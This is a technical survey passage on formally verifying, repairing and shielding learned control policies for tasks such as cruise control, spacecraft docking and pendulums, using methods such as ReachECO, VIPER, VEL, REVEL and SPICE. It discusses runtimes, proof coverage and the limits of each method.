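A differentiable weightless controller (DWC) also takes one action per cell, but it consists of small lookup tables instead of units with weights. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, train it with gradients and then convert it exactly into a Boolean circuit. The circuit computes an action in four stages:

1. It compares each state variable with a list of thresholds and outputs one bit per threshold. With thresholds at −0.1, 0 and 0.1, a lean of 0.05 becomes 1, 1, 0. These thresholds define the cells.
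2. The bits pass through layers of lookup tables. Each table reads six bits and outputs one, so it can store any Boolean function of its inputs in 64 bits.
3. For each component of the action, the circuit counts how many of the final tables output 1.
4. Another table converts this count into an action, such as a torque.

Kresse and Lampert designed these controllers for speed and low energy use. On a reconfigurable chip, a decision can take as little as one clock cycle and use only a few nanojoules. On five simulated robots in MuJoCo, including a humanoid, the controllers earned rewards competitive with those of ordinary deep networks. These results do not prove that the controllers are safe. A safety proof for the humanoid would have to handle far more state variables than any of the systems verified with BBReach have.

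### Turning a failed proof into a repair

Retraining a controller that fails verification may fix the failure but introduce others elsewhere. Kresse and colleagues developed ReachECO, which instead changes the action only in selected cells. It is named after engineering change orders, the small corrections that chip designers make to a finished circuit.

Changing only the last action before a collision isn't enough. In the cruise-control task, a car approaches another that drives at constant speed, and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. Full braking reduces the closing speed at 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so this is a test problem rather than a realistic car. At a closing speed of v m/s, the car needs a gap of v²/200 metres to avoid a collision. At 20 m/s it needs 2 metres, so a gap of 1.9 metres is too short. One step of full braking leaves a closing speed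 of 10 m/s and a gap of 0.4 metres, when the car needs 0.5. No action from the 1.9-metre gap can prevent the collision, so the repair has to change an earlier action.

ReachECO finds the right point by working backwards:

1. It computes reachable boxes forward in time until one of them could enter an unsafe state or a state already known to be lost.
2. It searches for another action in that box's cell. Every box that could follow must also have a safe action.
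3. If no action works, it goes back one step and looks for a safe sequence that is one step longer. It can also record states as lost, so that later searches avoid them.
4. A constraint solver chooses one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs found so far, staying close to the original controller where possible. If the repairs conflict, ReachECO goes back further.
5. The forward analysis resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

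The procedure stops when it reaches a time limit or when the new reachable set lies inside the previous one. In the second case, the controller is safe indefinitely. Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns as certified is safe for the stated period, assuming the dynamics and their bounds are correct. They also prove that the search always ends under certain assumptions. It may end with "unknown", but if it tries every action, it finds a repair if these bounds can certify one.

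In a DWC, the repair becomes an additional circuit that uses the existing threshold bits to detect a repaired cell and adds a correction to the count. In every other cell, the output is bit-for-bit unchanged.

### Cruise control and the comparison with ReLU networks

Kresse and colleagues trained five DWCs for cruise control, each with a grid of 82 by 82 cells (6,724). Before repair, between 12% and 33% of simulated runs ended in a collision. ReachECO certified all five controllers for unlimited time, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, largely because collisions carry a heavy penalty.

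The repair was fast partly because the stopping-distance formula gives the exact set of lost states. For starting gaps of up to 30 metres, ReachECO took 3 seconds with this set, 29 seconds when it had to learn the lost states during the search, and 163 seconds when it didn't learn them. For gaps of up to 100 metres without the formula, some searches had to look at least 11 steps ahead. Considering all 11 possible actions was too slow at that depth, so the search tried only full braking and took 19 seconds.

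The next table compares four methods for gaps of up to 100 metres. All four used the exact set of lost states. REASSURE adds a local patch to a ReLU network. NCubeV verifies ReLU networks by checking single actions against a region already proved safe.

| Repair and verifier | Controller | Time | States with a changed action | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | DWC | 2 s | 8.2% | yes |
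| Retraining with BBReach | DWC | 25 s | 96.9% | yes |
| Retraining with NCubeV | ReLU | 1,760 s | 47.8% | yes |
| REASSURE with NCubeV | ReLU | 88 s, repair only | 1.2% | no |

Local repair was about 12 times faster than retraining (2 seconds versus 25) and changed far fewer actions. The comparison is fairly direct because both rows use the same type of controller and closely related verification.

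Both times include every round of retraining and verification, so the 70-fold drop from 1,760 seconds to 25 doesn't measure how much easier DWCs are to verify than ReLU networks. The number of rounds depends on how well retraining works. The ReLU time also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,188 seconds. The verifiers differ too, and the reachability analysis for the DWCs runs on a graphics processor. A better test would put a ReLU network behind the same grid and verify it with BBReach. Both controllers would then take one action per cell and share any advantage that brings, so any remaining difference would come from the DWC's circuit.

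REASSURE changed the fewest actions, partly because the ReLU network was safer than most of the DWCs to begin with. But NCubeV doesn't support the patched network, so this experiment doesn't establish whether the repair was complete.

### Docking and driving around obstacles

The docking task is harder because the spacecraft has four state variables and needs more than 850 steps to reach the dock from some starting states. Its permitted speed falls as it approaches, from about 0.4 metres per second 100 metres away to 0.2 at the dock. Kresse and colleagues report that no entry in a 2025 verification competition could certify all of a smaller starting region. ReachECO certified three DWCs in 15 to 65 minutes.

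Each docking controller divides each axis into 162 intervals, which gives about 689 million cells. One controller needed no changes and another needed changes in 5 cells. The third was safe in only 76% of simulated runs from the starting region and needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Even a small change in behaviour can require a large circuit, as the patch for these cells used about 6,400 lookup tables, nearly as many as the 6,900 in the controller itself.

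In the last task, a car with four state variables has to drive around two obstacles. Its controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without colliding, but the reachability analysis found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO took 42 seconds to repair and certify the controller, changing the steering in 39 of its 40,000 cells.

The failed proof doesn't show that the original car could crash, because the computed sets also contain states the car can't reach. The 1,000 successful runs don't rule out a crash either. If they were independent samples, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 0.3%. Some of the repaired cells lie in areas that the simulated runs almost never visited, so more runs of the same kind would provide little evidence about them.

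## Replacing the network with a program or decision tree

A decision tree also divides the state space into cells. Each internal node compares one state variable with a threshold, and each leaf gives an action. Unlike a uniform grid, a tree can have small cells where the choice of action matters and large ones elsewhere. A leaf can hold a formula instead of a fixed action. Programs are more flexible than trees because one condition can combine several variables.

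Training a tree directly by reinforcement learning is difficult. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) tried an earlier method for doing this on the cart-pole task, and it reached a reward of only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 simulated runs. They used distillation instead. An ordinary network first learns the task, then labels states with the actions it would take. A simpler policy learns to imitate these examples and replaces the network.

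### How VIPER trains a tree

Bastani and colleagues' method, VIPER, needs a trained network and its value estimates Q(s, a). These give the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and following the network afterwards. VIPER repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. The first round runs the network, and later rounds run the latest tree.
2. Label these states with the network's actions and add them to the data from earlier rounds.
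3. Draw a training set from all the data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm for decision trees.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the best tree from any round. The first two steps come from DAgger, an earlier imitation method. They matter because a tree that makes a mistake can reach states the network never visits, and the tree needs examples of how to recover.

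The weight in step 3 is V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the expected reward if the network chooses every action and the minimum is over all actions. It measures how much the worst action would reduce the expected reward. Suppose one wrong push near upright lowers a pendulum's expected reward from 100 to 99, but the same mistake at a large lean lets the pendulum fall and lowers the expected reward from 100 to 5. The weights are 1 and 95, so the second state appears 95 times as often in the training set.

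Bastani and colleagues use the example of a corridor to show why agreement with the network alone is a poor target. The best policy walks left and takes an exit just before the end. A policy that always walks left agrees with the best policy in every state but one, but it misses the exit and gets no reward. A policy that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but gets nearly the full reward.

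The same problem appears in Gross (2026), *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, where large language models wrote and edited the weights of small networks. In one run, editing raised a network's agreement with the optimal actions to 98.4% but made it violate a safety requirement. A further edit fixed the violation.

The weighting makes trees much smaller. On Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, they needed 127 and 3,459 nodes. Bastani and colleagues also prove a bound on the reward lost by imitation. The bound assumes a kind of learning algorithm that doesn't exist for trees, so VIPER is a heuristic.

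Harder tasks can require large trees. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned a reward of 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189. Bastani and colleagues report no proof for this tree. Later, *MoËT* (2019) extended the approach to mixtures of trees, and *MAVIPER* (2022) extended it to several agents.

### One query per leaf

Here is a tree with two leaves for the pendulum:

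- If θ ≤ 0.1, then u = −2θ − 2ω.
- Otherwise, u = −3θ − 2ω.

For small leans, the next lean is θ + 0.1ω in both leaves. The next velocity is −0.1θ + 0.8ω in the first leaf and −0.2θ + 0.8ω in the second.

To prove that V = 3θ² + 2θω + ω² falls at every step, the verifier needs one query per leaf. The changes in V are

- −0.19θ² + 0.02θω − 0.17ω² in the first leaf, and
- −0.36θ² − 0.16θω − 0.17ω² in the second.

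Both are negative everywhere except at the target, so V decreases whichever leaf applies, and the order in which the pendulum visits the leaves doesn't matter.

A ReLU network can have exponentially many linear pieces, but a binary tree with n nodes has only (n + 1)/2 leaves. VIPER's 769-node tree, for example, has 385 leaves.

This advantage can disappear when the verifier follows reachable sets. Suppose θ starts between 0.08 and 0.12 and ω between −0.1 and 0.1. This box crosses the split at θ = 0.1, so the verifier cuts it in two and applies a different formula to each piece:

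| Lean before the step | Lean after the step | Velocity after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 to 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.11 | −0.090 to 0.072 |
| 0.10 to 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.13 | −0.104 to 0.060 |

Both new boxes cross the split again, so the second step has four pieces and the third has eight. If every piece kept crossing, the tenth step would have 1,024. In a larger tree, a single box can overlap many leaves. The growth stops when the boxes no longer cross the split, and merging similar boxes can also limit it.

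*VESPA* (2026) verifies trees with one fixed action per leaf in this way. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region, so splitting a box along the leaf edges is exact. A piece cut from a zonotope is generally not a zonotope, so the method encloses each piece in a new zonotope, which makes the analysis less precise.

In 2023, Schilling and colleagues applied reachability analysis to decision trees in continuous time. If a tree chooses an action only at fixed times, the verifier has to split the reachable set only at those times, but it must also enclose the motion between them.

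A proof about a distilled tree doesn't cover the network that the tree imitates. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* instead converts the network into a tree that computes the same function, so a proof about either one covers both. To keep the formulas short, the verifier can compute a reachable set every few steps, but errors then accumulate.

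### What VIPER's experiments proved

VIPER's trees matched the network's perfect reward on Pong, a simplified version of the game and the cart-pole. The proofs cover very different properties.

| Task | Tree nodes | What the proof covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | The action stays the same near each of five states | 2.9 s per state |
| Toy Pong | 31 before repair | The paddle never misses the ball | under 5 s |
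| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | The pole stays up for 10 steps | 1.5 s |
| Cart-pole, balancing | 3, with linear leaves | The system converges from a small region | 3.9 s |

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the tree wins. They instead calculated how far each state variable could change before the tree chose a different action. For the five random states they checked, this distance was between 0.5 and 2.8. The tree received the positions and motion of the ball and paddle, not the image on the screen.

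In the toy version, a wall replaces the opponent, and the ball never slows down. The proof starts with the ball in the upper half of the screen and shows that it always returns there within a fixed number of steps, so the proof covers unlimited time. It assumes a minimum vertical speed, because otherwise the ball could take arbitrarily long to return.

The tree had a perfect average over 50 test games, but the solver Z3 found a case in which it loses. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues fixed this in two separate ways, by adding a node with a safer action or by making the paddle slightly longer. Z3 proved that the tree never loses with either fix. The original network did not fail in this case, though it may have failed in others.

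The published formula for this proof seems to contain an error. A NIPS 2018 reviewer asked why it joins the rules of motion for different regions with "or". Each rule is automatically true when the ball is outside its region, so the formula as printed would let the ball move anywhere. The proof would then fail for every controller, which suggests that the error is only in the printed formula.

The cart-pole safety proof is much weaker than the one for toy Pong. It covers 10 steps of a linear approximation, starting with all four state variables between −0.05 and 0.05, while a full run lasts 200 steps.

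A controller can earn a perfect reward on the cart-pole without converging to the target. In the version that *MoËT* describes, it only has to keep the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 200 steps. Neither the original network nor its tree was stable, so for the stability proof Bastani and colleagues trained a new tree to imitate a controller based on a linear-quadratic regulator. They then used a polynomial approximation of the dynamics to certify convergence from all states within 0.03 of the target on every axis.

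This proof covers only the leaf that contains the target, so it is essentially a proof about one linear controller. Bastani and colleagues take the region of attraction to be the part of the certified set that lies inside this leaf. That isn't sufficient in general, because the system can move into another leaf while V falls. In the two-leaf pendulum example, a lean of 0.1 with an outward velocity of 0.1 crosses the split in one step. The one-leaf proof is valid for V < 0.02, because that whole set lies inside the leaf.

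### Searching for a program that has a proof

In 2018, Verma and colleagues proposed programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, mainly to produce policies that people could read. They used program synthesis, an automatic search through possible programs, to imitate a trained policy. According to Bastani and colleagues, networks outperformed these programs even on the cart-pole task.

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, made a safety proof part of the search. For a pendulum, they chose programs of the form u = aθ + bω and started with both coefficients at zero. The method runs the program, compares its actions with the network's, and makes small random changes to the coefficients to find a closer match. Reaching an unsafe state carries a large penalty. The result was

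u = −12.05θ − 5.87ω.

A solver then looks for a polynomial barrier function that never increases from one step to the next. The pendulum starts within 20 degrees of upright and must never reach 90. If the proof fails, the method uses counterexamples to search for another program. The proof covers unlimited time, but it applies to a polynomial approximation of the dynamics.

Zhu and colleagues don't expect such a simple program to perform as well as the network. They cite earlier experiments in which a linear controller could keep a robot standing but could not learn to make it walk efficiently. A program may therefore keep a system safe even if it does the task poorly, so they use theirs as a backup for the network.

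### Training a program with feedback from the verifier

In *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (2023), Wang and Zhu replace the network with a program. Their method, VEL, first learns the program's structure and coefficients by reinforcement learning. It then tries to verify the program and, if the proof fails, adjusts the coefficients to make it succeed.

One task is to steer an oscillator with two state variables around an obstacle and into a small target region within 120 steps. The program has one condition and two linear rules. While 28.33x₁ + 4.23x₂ + 4.16 is negative, one rule steers the system away from the obstacle. Once the expression becomes positive, the other rule brings the system to the target.

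The condition divides the task into two simpler parts. VEL uses a sigmoid function to blend the two rules smoothly instead of switching abruptly between them, so the verifier can bound the whole program as one formula rather than handle each part separately. This avoids the growing number of pieces in the tree example, but the proof applies to the blended program, not to one with an abrupt switch.

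The analyser Flow* computes sets that enclose all the states the system can reach at each step, including those between decisions. VEL's loss measures how far these sets extend into forbidden regions and how far the last set extends beyond the target. If x₁ must end between −0.05 and 0.05 but the computed range is −0.03 to 0.08, the loss is 0.03. A loss of zero proves the property. As in other certified training, the loss includes the looseness of the enclosures, so training can reduce that looseness.

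Flow* doesn't provide gradients, so VEL estimates them by comparing the loss when a small random change is added to the coefficients with the loss when the same change is subtracted. Each update therefore needs several runs of the verifier, which is practical only if each run is fast.

VEL produced a verified program for all 14 test problems. Seven passed without adjustment, and the other seven needed adjustment because the enclosures were too loose. Three of the proofs cover unlimited time. In one of them, a pendulum that starts with its lean and velocity both between −0.1 and 0.1 always returns to this region and never passes 90 degrees in between.

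### Verification time compared with networks

Wang and Zhu also verified neural networks on the same tasks, using the tools ReachNN* and Verisig. The table shows some of the times in seconds. Depth is the number of levels in the program's syntax tree. VEL's times are for the final proof only.

| Task | Program depth | VEL | Network, hidden layers × units | ReachNN* | Verisig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
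| B1 | 2 | 27 | 2 × 20 | 69 | 49 |
| Pendulum, unlimited time | 2 | 0.95 | 3 × 64 | 57 | not proved |
| Cruise control | 3 | 5.6 | 3 × 20 | not proved | 1,512 |
| Quadrotor | 5 | 2.2 | 2 × 20 | not applicable | 697 |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 9.0 | 2 × 64 | not proved | not proved |
| Mountain car | 3 | 233 | 2 × 16 | not applicable | 52 |

At least one of the two tools verified the network on 10 of the 14 tasks. On nine of these, VEL's final proof was 1.8 to 315 times faster than that of the faster of the two tools. On the tenth, mountain car, it was 4.5 times slower. Wang and Zhu caution that they did not intend to compare the tools, and the times reflect differences in both the verifiers and the controllers.

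Before any adjustment, 7 of the 14 programs passed verification, compared with 10 of the 14 networks, although two tools were available for the networks. The main benefit of the programs was that verification was fast enough to repeat during training. For cruise control, verifying and adjusting the program took 196 seconds in total, while a single proof for the network took 1,512 seconds.

Bastani and colleagues' comparison on Atari Pong has a similar limitation. They used the exact solver Reluplex to measure how far each of the same five states could change before a network changed its action. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and did not finish the fifth within an hour. The same measurement on the tree took 2.9 seconds per state and gave more precise answers. But this network was not the one the tree imitated, and Reluplex is now old.

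The two papers from 2026 don't provide a direct comparison, because *VESPA* verifies trees on continuous states, while Gross verifies networks on finite models with random transitions. In Gross's experiments, the model checker runs the network on each reachable state to get its action, then calculates the exact probability that the requirement holds. This procedure would work the same way for a tree, so replacing a network with a tree is much less useful when the model is finite.

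### When the simpler controller is less safe

A short formula is easier to read and analyse than a deep network, but it may behave worse. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023), Cyranka, Church and Lessard tested this on a pendulum and on a cart that has to swing a pole upright.

They trained a deep network for each task, then derived a small network and short formulas from it. Imitating the deep network was not enough on its own. One pendulum formula scored −1,061 before they tuned its coefficients for reward, compared with −149 for the deep network. They also tested a published formula by Landajuela and colleagues.

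The table shows the average score on the pendulum over 100 runs, where 0 is the best possible. Both simulators use steps of 0.05 seconds. The training simulator updates the angle with the new velocity, and the other uses the old velocity.

| Controller | Training simulator | Changed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 |
| Formula, tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 |
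| Published formula | −150 | −703 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | −157 | −304 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |

The published formula and the deep network scored almost the same in the training simulator, but only the deep network kept its score in the changed one. The changed simulator is a harsh test because it updates the angle with the old velocity, which can add energy to the motion, as in the earlier example of a pendulum that swings 1% wider at each step. However, the formulas also had problems when the simulation became more accurate.

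Cyranka and colleagues searched for starting states that led to low scores and found trajectories that never settle upright. They then used interval arithmetic to prove that some of these trajectories repeat forever. The gradient-tuned formula has such a trajectory even in its training simulator. The published formula has such trajectories in the same type of simulator when the time step is 0.01 seconds or shorter.

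The worst 1,000-step run they found for one of their own formulas in the training simulator scored −9,870, the same as a pendulum that hangs straight down without moving for the whole run. The worst runs scored −927 for the small network and −426 for the deep one.

Cyranka and colleagues suggest that robustness increases with the number of parameters, but their results on the second task don't consistently support this. On that task, they searched for the worst 2,000-step run, using a score that also penalises speed. In one simulator, the small network's worst run scored −2.7 million, compared with −41,000 for the formula. With the time step halved, the deep network's worst run scored −396,000, compared with −11,000 for the formula. The study also covers only two tasks, and its formulas were tuned for average reward and have no safety proof.

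These results are evidence against using simplicity as a substitute for verification, but they don't show that a verified program is less safe than a network. Simplicity still helped with the proofs. On the second task, Cyranka and colleagues could prove how badly the formula and the small network perform on certain runs. They couldn't do this for the deep network because the interval bounds grew too wide as they passed repeatedly through its layers of 400 and 300 units.

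## Guarding a learned policy with symbolic checks

Zhu and colleagues used their verified program in a shield, where the program took over from the network only when the network's action might be unsafe. A shield can check actions from any source, including a language-model agent.

### What a shield needs

A shield has four parts:

- The model gives the states that can follow from a state and an action.
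- The safety rule defines the states that the system must avoid.
- The recoverable set contains states from which the system can obey the rule from then on.
- The fallback policy supplies the replacement action.

Anderson (2023), in *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning*, calls the check a monitor and uses "shield" only for the fallback. The monitor accepts the network's action only if the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards.

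Consider a car driving towards a wall. Each second, the gap shrinks by the current speed, and the car can then keep its speed or change it by 5 m/s. The rule is that the gap must stay above zero. Braking fully from 10 m/s, the car covers 10 metres, then 5, and stops, so it needs a gap of more than 15 metres. From 15 m/s it needs more than 30.

Suppose the car is 26 metres from the wall at 10 m/s and the network outputs "accelerate". After one second the gap is 16 metres and the speed is 15 m/s. After two seconds the gap is 1 metre, and even with full braking the speed is 10 m/s, so the car hits the wall in the third second. A check that covers only the next one or two steps would approve the acceleration, after which no action can prevent the crash. At higher speeds the check would have to cover more steps.

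The monitor only has to check whether the next state is in the recoverable set, which contains every state in which the gap exceeds the stopping distance. Accelerating leads to a gap of 16 metres at 15 m/s, which is too short to stop in, so the monitor rejects it. Keeping the same speed leads to a gap of 16 metres at 10 m/s, which is long enough.

The safety proof has two cases. If the monitor accepts an action, the next state is in the recoverable set. If it rejects the action, the fallback brakes fully. The gap and the remaining stopping distance then shrink by the same amount, so the car also stays in the set. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it holds for a network of any size, even one that chooses actions at random.

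But the proof depends on the model. If the road is wet and the brakes remove only 4 m/s each second, the car needs more than 18 metres to stop from 10 m/s. The shield would let the car reach a gap of 16 metres at that speed, and the car would crash. A model that covers both wet and dry roads prevents this, but it makes the car brake earlier on a dry road.

### How REVEL improves the fallback during training

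A poor fallback restricts the network unnecessarily. If the fallback slows the car by only 2 m/s each second, the car needs more than 30 metres to stop from 10 m/s, so the monitor blocks many actions that would be safe with full braking.

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduced REVEL, which updates the fallback as the network learns. REVEL also aims to keep every policy safe during training, not just the final one. The user supplies a worst-case model and a simple fallback g with a proof of safety. The proof is a set φ that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and that the system never leaves while g is in control.

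The combined policy takes the network's action if every state that could follow lies in φ. Otherwise it takes the action from g. REVEL then repeats four steps:

1. Lift: train a network to imitate g, and combine it with g and φ. Imperfect imitation doesn't affect safety, because the proof depends only on g, φ and the model.
2. Update: improve the network by reinforcement learning while the monitor checks its actions. This step doesn't change g or φ, so the proof remains valid.
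3. Project: fit a new symbolic policy to the combined policy. It consists of linear formulas, each for one region of the state space. REVEL splits a region in two, fits a formula to each half, and keeps the split if it improves the imitation.
4. Verify: prove that the new policy is safe and compute a new φ.

REVEL projects and verifies at the same time. It draws a box around the current coefficients of a linear formula and shrinks the box until interval-style analysis proves that every formula in it is safe. It then takes one step towards better imitation, moves the coefficients back into the box if they have left it, and draws a new box. Each proof therefore has to cover only a small range of formulas.

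The network learns nothing from steps where the fallback acts, because the result doesn't depend on the network's choice. Anderson and colleagues prove a bound on the performance lost during training, and the bound grows with the probability that the fallback takes over.

The method can in principle prove safety for unlimited time, but in the experiments the proofs cover only a fixed number of steps from any state in φ.

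### SPICE: looking ahead with a learned model

REVEL needs a handwritten model. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) presents SPICE, a method from the same group that learns the model from data. At each step, SPICE approximates this model by a linear formula with a bounded error near the current state. It then works backwards from the safety rule to find the weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive condition on the next few actions that guarantees safety.

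In one of their examples, a car must keep its speed v at or below 1. Each step adds 0.1 times the acceleration a, plus an unknown error of up to 0.01 in either direction. If v is now 0.9, the conditions for two steps are

0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01 ≤ 1 and 0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.02 ≤ 1.

These simplify to a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8. SPICE chooses the allowed sequence whose first action is closest to the network's proposal, and carries out only that action. If the network proposes 1, SPICE reduces it to 0.9, provided that the car can brake slightly in the next step. (The paper's answer is 0.8, which is correct if the car can't brake.)

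The safe region may consist of several overlapping pieces, such as the areas on either side of an obstacle. With two pieces, the system could follow 32 sequences of pieces over five steps, and the number doubles with each further step. SPICE avoids this growth by requiring the system to stay in one piece for the whole look-ahead, which excludes some safe actions.

The number of steps SPICE looks ahead also matters. With one step, it could easily reach a state with no safe action, as in the braking example. But looking very far ahead also increased violations on several tasks, because the model's errors accumulate until no sequence of actions satisfies the condition. SPICE then relies on a simple backup controller that can't always guarantee safety. Anderson and colleagues chose five steps.

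The guarantee is probabilistic. If the model's error exceeds its assumed limit with probability at most δ at each step, the system is safe after i steps within the look-ahead with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ. For δ = 1% and five steps, this bound is about 95%. The guarantee also assumes that the linear approximation is sound, and it doesn't cover the first round of training, when there is no model yet.

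### Violations, reward and training time

Both papers used the same ten simulated tasks. Four involve driving under a speed limit, and three involve steering around an obstacle. The other three are mountain car, a pendulum with a limit on its angular velocity, and following another car without hitting it.

The main baseline is constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep the expected number of violations below a limit but provides no worst-case proof. The 2020 experiments also tested DDPG with a penalty for violations. The 2022 experiments tested a safety critic, a network that predicts whether an action will eventually lead to a violation. The table shows the number of violations during training.

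| Task | DDPG (2020) | CPO (2020) | CPO (2022) | Safety critic (2022) | SPICE (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 4 | 673 | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Racing loop | 4,956 | 22 | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road, noisy | 1,130 | 8,526 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road, 2D | 113 | 71 | 103 | 64 | 41 |
| Road, 2D, noisy | 107 | 0 | 286 | 37 | 31 |
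| Obstacle to the side | 12 | 1 | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle in the way | 96 | 119 | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |

DDPG and CPO each violated the rule on eight of the ten tasks. The 2020 paper reports no violation count for REVEL because a proof rules out violations within the stated number of steps, provided that the hand-written model covers everything the system can do.

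CPO's results differ greatly between the two papers. On the noisy road, for example, its count was 8,526 in one and 0 in the other. The papers used different implementations and training lengths, so the exact size of any advantage over CPO is uncertain.

SPICE had 73% fewer violations than the safety critic, according to the paper's geometric average. Most of this difference comes from two tasks, mountain car and the one with an obstacle to the side. On the other six tasks where both methods had violations, the reduction by the same average was only about 8%, and SPICE did worse on three of them. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the critic can detect dangers beyond SPICE's five-step look-ahead.

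REVEL's safety usually came with little loss of performance. It matched or beat DDPG on seven tasks and was only slightly worse on two. It beat CPO on four tasks and was slightly worse on two. It outperformed a version with a fixed fallback on four tasks, and by a large margin on mountain car and the noisy road. In car following, REVEL closed the gap faster and braked later than the fixed-fallback version, but still avoided a crash.

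SPICE's reward was close to CPO's on most tasks in the 2022 experiments. In Anderson's later comparison on four of the tasks, CPO had the higher final reward on each. CPO scored 536 and SPICE 445 on car following, and CPO scored −50 and SPICE −527 on the two-dimensional road.

REVEL also made training much slower. Updating the fallback took less than two minutes in total for car following and for the pendulum, but between 1.5 and 7.7 hours on the other tasks, where it accounted for 87% of the training time on average.

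### Barrier functions as run-time filters

A barrier function B can replace SPICE's limited look-ahead with a condition on the current action. As before, B is negative in the safe region and zero at its boundary. The filter allows an action only if B rises no faster than −αB, where α is a positive constant. This limit is high far from the boundary and falls to zero as B approaches zero, so the system can't cross the boundary.

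For the continuous pendulum at small leans, θ̇ = ω and ω̇ = θ + u. With B = 3θ² + 2θω + ω² − 0.5 and α = 1, the condition on the torque u is

(6θ + 2ω)ω + (2θ + 2ω)(θ + u) ≤ −B.

At rest with a lean of 0.1 radian, the condition allows any torque up to 2.25. At a lean of 0.4, it requires a torque of at most −0.375. If the network proposes zero torque, the filter leaves it unchanged in the first case and replaces it with −0.375 in the second. The condition is linear in u, so finding the closest allowed action takes little computation.

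If the motor can produce at most 0.3 of torque in either direction, no action satisfies the condition at a lean of 0.4, so this choice of B and α gives no guarantee for that motor. The calculation also assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a digital controller holds each action for a short time.

### Running the shield only where the network is unproved

Checking every action can take much longer than running the network. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this cost by verifying the network in parts of its input space and running the shield only in the rest. Their method has five steps:

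1. Split the input space into boxes and use random samples to sort them into apparently safe and unsafe ones.
2. Check the apparently safe boxes with Marabou, an exact network verifier. Any box with a counterexample joins the unsafe ones.
3. Merge the unsafe boxes, which numbered about 60,000 in one task, into fewer and larger regions. These may include some safe states, which only means that the shield runs more often than necessary.
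4. Describe the regions by a compact logical formula. The main experiments omitted this step because it made the check slightly slower.
5. During operation, run the shield only when the current input lies in one of these regions.

In Particle World, an agent moves around obstacles using four distance sensors. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 networks and selected the five best, none of which had a collision in 100 random trials. The verifier Marabou still found unsafe inputs for all five. In a further test, these networks had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62% without a shield and zero with the full shield, which changed between 5.3% and 11.0% of the actions.

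The second task, Mapless Navigation, uses a simulated robot with seven lidar readings. The table shows the range over five networks for each task. It gives computing times as multiples of the time without a shield.

| Task | Time, shield always on | Time, shield on when needed | Share of steps with shield on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31 to 40 | 13 to 22 | 29% to 45% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 | 1.5 to 3.6 | 1% to 62% |

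In Particle World, the method cut computing time by 41% to 65%, but the shielded controller still took at least 13 times as long as the network alone. The method also ran the shield three to eight times for every action that the full shield had needed to change. The size of the slowdown depends on the set-up. The shield had 1,000 logical formulas to check, while the networks had only two hidden layers of 16 or 32 units, so the same shield would add proportionally less time to a larger network.

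The guarantee for the Mapless Navigation results is weaker because Corsi and colleagues saved time by using sampling instead of exact verification. An obstacle can also lie between two lidar rays, so the robot could collide even if it follows every rule.

### Does a shield make verification easier?

Marzari and colleagues object that neuro-symbolic methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". A hand-written barrier function can provide strong guarantees for the modelled system, but verifying a learned one brings back the usual scaling problems.

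The new problem may still be smaller than the original one, because designers can choose a fallback that is easy to analyse. The proof for the braking car takes only a few lines, regardless of the network's size.

The experiments partly support this reply. In 2020, Anderson and colleagues reported that the best available verifiers couldn't verify any of the networks from their benchmarks within half an hour. But if the published times cover all five updates in a training run, REVEL's own updates also averaged more than half an hour each on seven of the ten tasks. These times include fitting the new fallback as well as proving it safe, so the comparison isn't exact.

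In Particle World, generating the shield took 2.7 seconds, while verifying parts of one small network took about two hours on average on a computing cluster. However, this task needs only a very simple safety rule, that the agent must not move further than the nearest obstacle in its direction of travel. The agent has no momentum, so the shield doesn't need to account for stopping distance.

The difficulty therefore depends mainly on the recoverable set and the model, not on network size. For a system with many state variables, finding a recoverable set can be as hard as finding a barrier function. Unlike most shields, REVEL and SPICE handle continuous states and actions, but only on small simulated tasks.

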